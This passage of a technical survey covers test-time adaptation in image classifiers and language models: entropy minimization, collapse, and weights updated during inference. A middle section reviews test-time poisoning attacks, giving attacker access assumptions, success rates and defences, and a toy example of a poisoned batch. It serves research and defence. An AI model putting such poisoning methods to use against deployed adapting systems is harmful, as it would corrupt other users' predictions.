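In a test with the Transformer on sorted classes, plain entropy minimization scored 47.6%. Skipping images raised this to 53.1%, the search for insensitive weights to 54.5%, and the reset to 58.2%. The reset made a difference only on snow and frost, where it more than doubled accuracy.

SAR did worse than the frozen network in some cases, which its averages don't show. With group normalization and sorted classes, it scored 23.9% on snow, against 40.4% for the frozen network, and 7.1% on elastic distortion, against 18.7%. EATA also did slightly better than SAR on single images with the group-normalization network.

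The 2025 follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild*, keeps these safeguards and adds a bank of representative features. Niu and colleagues use it to penalize features that become redundant or unevenly distributed, so the method counters collapse inside the network as well as in its predictions. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) avoids gradient steps. It stores test images it classifies confidently and computes its adjustments from them with a direct formula, which also works when images arrive one at a time. The stored images still influence later predictions.

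### Poisoned batches

A run of lorries can spoil a classifier by accident, and someone may be able to do the same on purpose by poisoning, which means supplying data that damages a model's learning or, in this case, its adaptation. Suppose an attacker adds one odd image, with a wheel value of 32, to the mixed batch of pedestrians and cyclists. The mean rises from 4 to 8, and all three cyclists are now below average, although nobody has altered their images or the weights.

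In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who adds a few images to a batch of 200. They assumed the attacker knows the model's current weights and can read all the other images in the batch. The attacker does not need the training data and, in most experiments, does not know which adaptation method is running.

An attacker who put ten malicious images in an ImageNet-C batch could make the model give one chosen, unaltered image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials. This held for all six adaptation methods tested. On CIFAR-10-C, about a quarter of trials succeeded with ten malicious images and at least 83% with 40. Re-estimating statistics alone was usually the most vulnerable method, and adding gradient steps gave little protection.

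An attacker could also try to raise the error across a whole batch. Twenty malicious images raised Tent's error on the rest of an ImageNet-C batch from 45.5% to 75.0%. A frozen ResNet-50 gets about 60% wrong at the same severity, so the attack more than cancelled the benefit of adapting. A subtler version on CIFAR-10-C succeeded against its single target in more than 75% of trials while lowering accuracy on the other images by only about two points, which would make it hard to notice.

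*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He et al., 2023) studies damage that persists after the poisoned images have gone. The attacker cannot see the model's weights, design or answers, but knows the adaptation method and can collect data similar to the training set. In a method that keeps a running average of normalization statistics, ten poisoned images reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. For test-time training with rotation, 50 poisoned images reduced accuracy under glass blur to 30.9%, half that of the frozen network. Tent was more resistant, losing 12.5 points in fog after 40 poisoned batches, or 8,000 images.

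The damage was reversible. With the running-average method, 500 clean images after the attack brought accuracy under glass blur back to about 66%, whether the attacker had sent 50 or 500 poisoned images. When the 500 clean images came before the 500 poisoned ones, accuracy was only 44.4%. Cong and colleagues point out that even a temporary drop could cause an accident.

### How much access is realistic?

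*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that both studies assumed too much. Users of an online service cannot normally see one another's images, and an adapting model's weights change with every batch. Cong and colleagues' attacker needs access to neither the images nor the weights, but in their main tests it sends all the poisoned data in one uninterrupted run.

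Su and colleagues gave their attacker the model's design and original weights, which is plausible if the operator started from a public model. The attacker can see the model's answers to their own images but can't see other users' images, which arrive in the same stream. The table shows error rates in percent on other users' CIFAR-10-C images. The frozen model's error rate was 43.8%.

| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adjusted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adjusted | Stronger of Su and colleagues' two attacks |
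|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Under these conditions, the earlier attacks did much less harm, and hardly any to CoTTA or ROID. On ImageNet-C, every method performed better than the frozen model under every attack in the comparison. One older type of poison even reduced Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C, from 60.3% to 33.9%.

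Even with limited access, Su and colleagues' attacks pushed the weaker methods' error on CIFAR-10-C above the frozen model's, far above it for Tent and slightly above it for EATA. Knowing the current weights gave the attacker little or no further advantage against Tent. An attack therefore does not require insider access to the whole batch, although the precise control over a single prediction that Wu and colleagues achieved might.

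A more basic requirement is that the attacker and the victim use the same adapting model. A service that gave each customer a separate copy, with separate batches, would confine the damage to the attacker's copy. But it would need more memory, and each copy would have fewer images to learn from.

### Which defences helped

Cong and colleagues tried simple ways of cleaning up the images, such as reducing the number of colours, compressing them and randomly resizing them, but accuracy still fell. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images in the original training, stopped the decline in their test on rotation. But it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times longer.

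Wu and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped. With eight malicious images in an ImageNet-C batch, it lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Blending in the training statistics helped too, because an attacker cannot change them. With a weight of 0.6 on those statistics, adversarially trained models kept their accuracy on corrupted images, and attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded in only about 20% of trials. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that more malicious images could overcome these defences.

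Su and colleagues recommend four practices that other researchers had introduced mostly to prevent accidental collapse: skipping uncertain images, using altered copies of images, averaging the weights over time, and randomly restoring some weights to their original values. CoTTA combines the last three, which fits its good results. Skipping uncertain images is a weaker defence on its own, since EATA does this and still suffered badly from poisoned images that the model classified confidently but wrongly.

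Episodic methods such as MEMO avoid the problem because they adapt to each image using that image alone. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, MEMO raised the Transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 39.1% on all three difficult streams, well short of SAR's 56% to 58%. With the group-normalized ResNet-50, MEMO took 15.5 hours to process 50,000 images, while SAR took just under two minutes.

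## Present language models that update weights during inference

Information from a document normally stays in a large language model's context window, the recent text that attention can reach. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to also update some of the model's weights as it processes text.

Two projects ran dynamic evaluation on newer models. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) used Transformers of up to a billion weights, and *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) used current open models of up to 27 billion. Two other projects use the original training to prepare the network for later updates. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces layers that each contain a small model and train it on the incoming text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and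 colleagues, 2025) updates some of a Transformer's ordinary layers. Yu Sun, who led the 2020 work on image rotation, also led these last two projects.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, adapt a chatbot to questions that have no answers attached. Their method is called TLM. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, train an agent in the middle of a task, on the record of the task so far. (Their lead author is not the Wang of any earlier paper here.)

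The table lists these designs alongside three older ones. A token is a word or part of a word, and an MLP is the small network that follows attention in each block of a Transformer.

| Design | Training signal | Weights that change | How long changes last | What holds them near the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation, 2018 | next word of the text | all | one test text | pull toward the trained weights |
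| Rotation, online version | auxiliary task | trunk | whole stream | small steps |
| Tent | own predictions | normalization scales and shifts | until someone resets it | few adjustable weights |
| Rannen-Triki and colleagues | next token | all | one book, or 100 books | reset at each book, or only small steps |
| Saka | next token | one matrix per MLP, last quarter of blocks | one document | reset, few adjustable weights |
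| Test-time-training layers | reconstruction task learned in training | small model inside each layer | one text | fresh start, all other weights frozen |
| End-to-end test-time training | next token | MLPs in the last quarter of blocks | one text | fresh start, a second MLP that stays fixed |
| TLM | next token of the prompts | small adapter | one set of 5,000 prompts | few adjustable weights |
| Agents | own text, observations or summaries | small adapter | one task | reset, less weight on repeated text |

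None of the newer designs in the table uses the 2018 technique of pulling the weights back toward their trained values. Most reset the weights before the next text. They also learn mainly from text that the model did not write, whereas the image methods that collapsed learned from their own predictions and kept the changes for hundreds of thousands of images. Those collapses are therefore weak evidence about a model that reads one document and resets, but they are more relevant to designs that keep their changes or train on their own output.

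### A hundred books in a row

Rannen-Triki and colleagues came closest to a long-stream test. They trained their models on web text and then on old books, and tested them on 100 further books as a single stream of 11.8 million tokens, updating the weights every 128 tokens. The models were therefore updated about 92,000 times, close to the roughly 117,000 steps in each of the long image streams.

The frozen model's total loss over the stream was 26.73 million nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A model that kept its weight changes throughout had a loss of 26.38 million, and one that returned to its starting weights at each new book had a loss of 26.20 million. Continual adaptation therefore improved on the frozen model, but only by about two thirds as much as adaptation with resets.

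Part of the loss came at the transitions between books. Just after a new book began, the model that had kept its weight changes often did worse than the frozen one, because it had specialized in the earlier books. This measured effect resembles what might happen to the street camera when the fog lifts. The model recovered because the new book supplied correct labels from its first page, which an image stream would not do.

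The resets required knowing where each book began. Rannen-Triki and colleagues left automatic detection of such points to later work. They also tried several learning rates and reported the best one for each experiment, which a user could not choose in advance.

### Adaptation against a longer context

Gradient steps and a longer context window both let a model use earlier text, so Rannen-Triki and colleagues compared them using equal compute, with windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens. The short window with adaptation performed better for models trained only on web text, but the long window performed better after training on 10,000 books. Adaptation lowered the loss in both cases, and helped most when the distribution shift was large, as it had been for the Spanish text in 2017.

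Saka kept their interval of 128 tokens and tested a window sixteen times longer. On 20 books of 32,000 tokens each, a frozen model with 1.7 billion weights had a loss of 3.093 nats per token when limited to the last 2,000 tokens of context. Giving it all the preceding text lowered the loss only to 3.091, while taking gradient steps with the short window lowered it to 2.922.

This gain from adaptation did not extend to questions about what the model had read. On a test with facts planted in a text of 4,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion weights got 84% right with the whole text in view and 32% with only the last 2,000 tokens. Updating its weights on the whole text first gave 31%. Saka found no meaningful recovery on any of the long-text benchmarks tested and concludes that the weights had picked up style and vocabulary. The model that continued a Spanish text with invented Spanish words had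 shown much the same thing.

The benefit also depends on the architecture. Loss fell by 5% to 8% in models with ordinary attention, but by less than 1% in models that replace most of it with linear attention, which already updates a running summary at every token. At the learning rate that suited the ordinary models, one of the linear-attention models got worse on all 12 books.

Updates on correct labels can also do harm. After Saka trained a model on 30 separate facts, 20 times each, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of the drop came from the model failing to mark its final answer in the expected way, but more lenient grading still showed a drop of 14 points. Models don't read a document 20 times in normal use, so this is a warning about storing facts in weights more than about updating weights while reading.

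### Layers that contain a small model

In a test-time-training layer, the hidden state of a recurrent network becomes a small model with weights W, either a single matrix or a two-layer network. For each token x, the layer

1. computes an input Kx, a target Vx and a query Qx, where K, V and Q are matrices fixed after the original training;
2. takes a gradient step on W to reduce the squared error (f(Kx; W) − Vx)², where f is the small model;
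3. outputs f(Qx; W), using the new W.

Suppose W is a single number that starts at 0 and f multiplies its input by W. A token gives an input of 1 and a target of 3. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (0 − 3) × 1 = −6, so with a learning rate of 0.25, W rises to 1.5. If the same token comes again, W rises to 2.25. A later token with a query of 1 then gets an output of 2.25, so W has approximately stored the target. In practice, Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for 16 tokens at a time because processing them one by one is slow.

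This is an auxiliary task, like predicting rotation, but it is learned during training. Training adjusts K, V, Q, the starting W and the learning rate so that the whole network predicts the next token well after the inner steps. This addresses the main weakness of rotation prediction, where the auxiliary loss could fall while the classifier got worse, but only for text like the training text. After a large distribution shift, the learned task may no longer help.

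Sun and colleagues tested networks of up to 1.3 billion weights. With 2,000 tokens of context, the single-matrix version did about as well as Mamba, a recurrent model. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, both versions' perplexity kept falling with more context, as a Transformer's did, while Mamba's stopped falling after 16,000 tokens. The two-layer version made better use of long texts but ran slowly, and the paper leaves open whether its benefits will justify the time.

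They also prove that, with a linear model, a starting W of zero, a learning rate of ½ and every gradient computed at the starting weights, the layer is identical to linear attention. Much of what is now called "updating weights during inference" could therefore equally be called "memory". *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) usefully distinguishes fast weights, which belong to one sequence, from slow weights, which stay fixed during use. Tent and its successors, by contrast, changed the slow weights during use.

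So damage to W cannot outlast the text. Damage could still build up within a text, and 32,000 tokens give only 2,000 batches of gradients. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested a later version on texts eight times as long as those it had trained on, and it still retrieved a planted passkey more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging for longer texts, but the test covered only one skill on one kind of text.

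### Training a model to be updated

Tandon and colleagues build on dynamic evaluation, which they credit to Mikolov and Krause. Their model has an attention window of 8,000 tokens and takes a gradient step on the next-token loss after every 1,000 tokens. They also change the original training. Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, even though dynamic evaluation will update them. Tandon and colleagues instead update the weights on each training text as they would on a test text, and train the starting weights to lower the resulting loss. This requires gradients of gradients, because training has to account for how the starting weights affect each update.

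In a toy Transformer without attention, ordinary dynamic evaluation improved only slightly on the frozen network. With the new training, the same kind of update nearly matched full attention.

The model averages gradients over 1,000 tokens before each update, because updating on single tokens could make the gradients explode. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in training. Attention and normalization layers are frozen because changing them in the inner steps made training unstable. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts. Updating one or three was too few, and updating twelve was hardly better than six.

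With 3 billion weights, the model had a lower loss than a full-attention Transformer at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens it also read the text 2.7 times faster. Part of the loss advantage existed before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because their starting weights need to suit only the next 1,000 tokens, while a frozen model's weights must suit the whole text. The comparison therefore mixes a gain from training with a gain from adapting, as comparisons with the plain network did in the rotation experiments. Freezing this model is also a poor fallback, because its weights were trained to be updated.

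The updating model is poor at retrieving details. On three tests of finding a planted string in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, and the updating model 6%, 5% and 3%. It also trains 3.4 times slower than full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of its training. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, try to avoid this slower training by adding updates to existing models, changing only the last matrix of each MLP.

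A text of 128,000 tokens gives 128 updates. On the image benchmarks, ETA was still improving at that point and collapsed much later, so a test of this length would have missed the collapse. The comparison is only an analogy, because real text supplies better labels than ETA had. The hundred-book experiment also suggests that next-token updates can continue for far longer, although it used models without the special training.

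The model also updates its weights on its own text as it generates it. Tandon and colleagues gave it 8,000 tokens and had it generate 8,000 more, enough for about eight of these updates. The generated text was more predictable to a separate language model than the full-attention model's text, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. Eight updates are too few to show the slow drift that self-training can cause. Predictability is also an awkward measure here because repetitive text would score well.

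### Learning from unanswered prompts

Hu and colleagues train the model on the text of a user's question, without an answer. This lowers the question's perplexity, in the hope that the model will then answer better. They compare this method with Tent and EATA, which they adapted to language models. Their version of Tent lowers the entropy of 80 tokens that the model generates.

The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The first four columns show overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, and the GSM8K column shows the percentage of correct answers. "Online" means the model answers prompts as they arrive and updates its weights once every 100 prompts.

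| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 24.5 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 23.3 | 76.1 |
| Tent | 7.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 75.8 |
| EATA | 20.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| TLM | 32.1 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 32.4 | 80.7 |
| Tent, online | 8.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.9 | not reported |
| TLM, online | 27.9 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 24.6 | not reported |

Tent and EATA, which minimize entropy, scored below the frozen model in most of the TLM paper's comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that entropy minimization can severely degrade a language model, much as it does an image classifier. The drop may depend on the learning rate, as it does with images. Tent hardly changed the score on GSM8K, where TLM used a far lower learning rate than on the other tests.

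The two kinds of signal also call for opposite choices of data. EATA skips uncertain images, while TLM skips prompts that are easy for the model and gives more weight to hard ones, because the model can learn from surprising text written by a person.

Lowering the loss on a question may not improve the answer, which is the gradient-agreement problem again. Hu and colleagues assume that the gradients for the question and the answer have a non-negative inner product, and found this in 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs. As with rotation, these results are averages, and the check requires the answers. It does not show what would happen with misleading questions or with a user who deliberately sends strange ones.

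Each test used 5,000 prompts from a single dataset, so the online version made at most 50 updates under one unchanging distribution shift. These tests resemble the early image tests, which ended before problems appeared. Hu and colleagues did check for forgetting, and found that training a small adapter preserved mathematical ability better than training all the weights.

Entropy minimization has also worked on language models. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large gains in reasoning from a single unlabelled example and a few training steps. Such early gains are expected from the results on image models, and they are little evidence of how the method performs after a thousand steps. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) cites Tent, warns that plain entropy minimization can collapse, and favours perplexity for models that generate text.

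### When the model writes its own training data

The feedback loop reappears more clearly in agents. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so if it trains on a record of its interactions, each update affects the text used for later updates. Wang and colleagues cite EATA, CoTTA and SAR on the danger of accumulated errors, and point out that those methods at least received their images from outside the model.

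In one test, agents did household tasks in a text-based world, with their weights updated every five steps and at most 50 steps per task. Agents that failed had usually begun to repeat themselves early on, and plain updates then trained them on the repetition. To counter this, the method counts a token less if it belongs to a phrase from earlier updates. For example, a phrase that has appeared three times counts a quarter as much as normal.

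A model with 9 billion weights had a success rate of 50.7% without updates. Training on the agent's own text raised it to 53.1%, or to 55.7% with the lower weight on repetition. For another model, plain updates made no difference beyond chance (22.4% to 22.1%), while updates with the lower weight on repetition raised the rate to 24.3%. The adapter resets after at most ten updates, so these results concern a short loop. The researchers acknowledge that repetition may be more a symptom of being stuck than its cause.

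Earlier work on adapting image models would be most relevant to language models whose updates persist across queries. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) resets the model after every query and leaves persistent updates to future work, warning that errors can accumulate. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes continual adaptation of language models as largely unexplored. Meanwhile, the engineering is advancing, and *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies how a server can train its next adapter from the requests and responses it has just handled.

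*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longer tests of learning from a model's own answers, an approach that includes reinforcement learning with self-generated rewards. Over 3,000 steps, a model with 0.6 billion weights learned from mathematics, general-knowledge and medical questions in turn, using the most common of its several answers to each question as a pseudo-label. Earlier skills declined after the subject changed, but they declined least with the paper's own method, which takes answers from slightly altered copies of the model and penalizes departures from the original. With one of the older methods, answers grew short and uniform, and the model solved fewer problems even when it had 32 tries at each.
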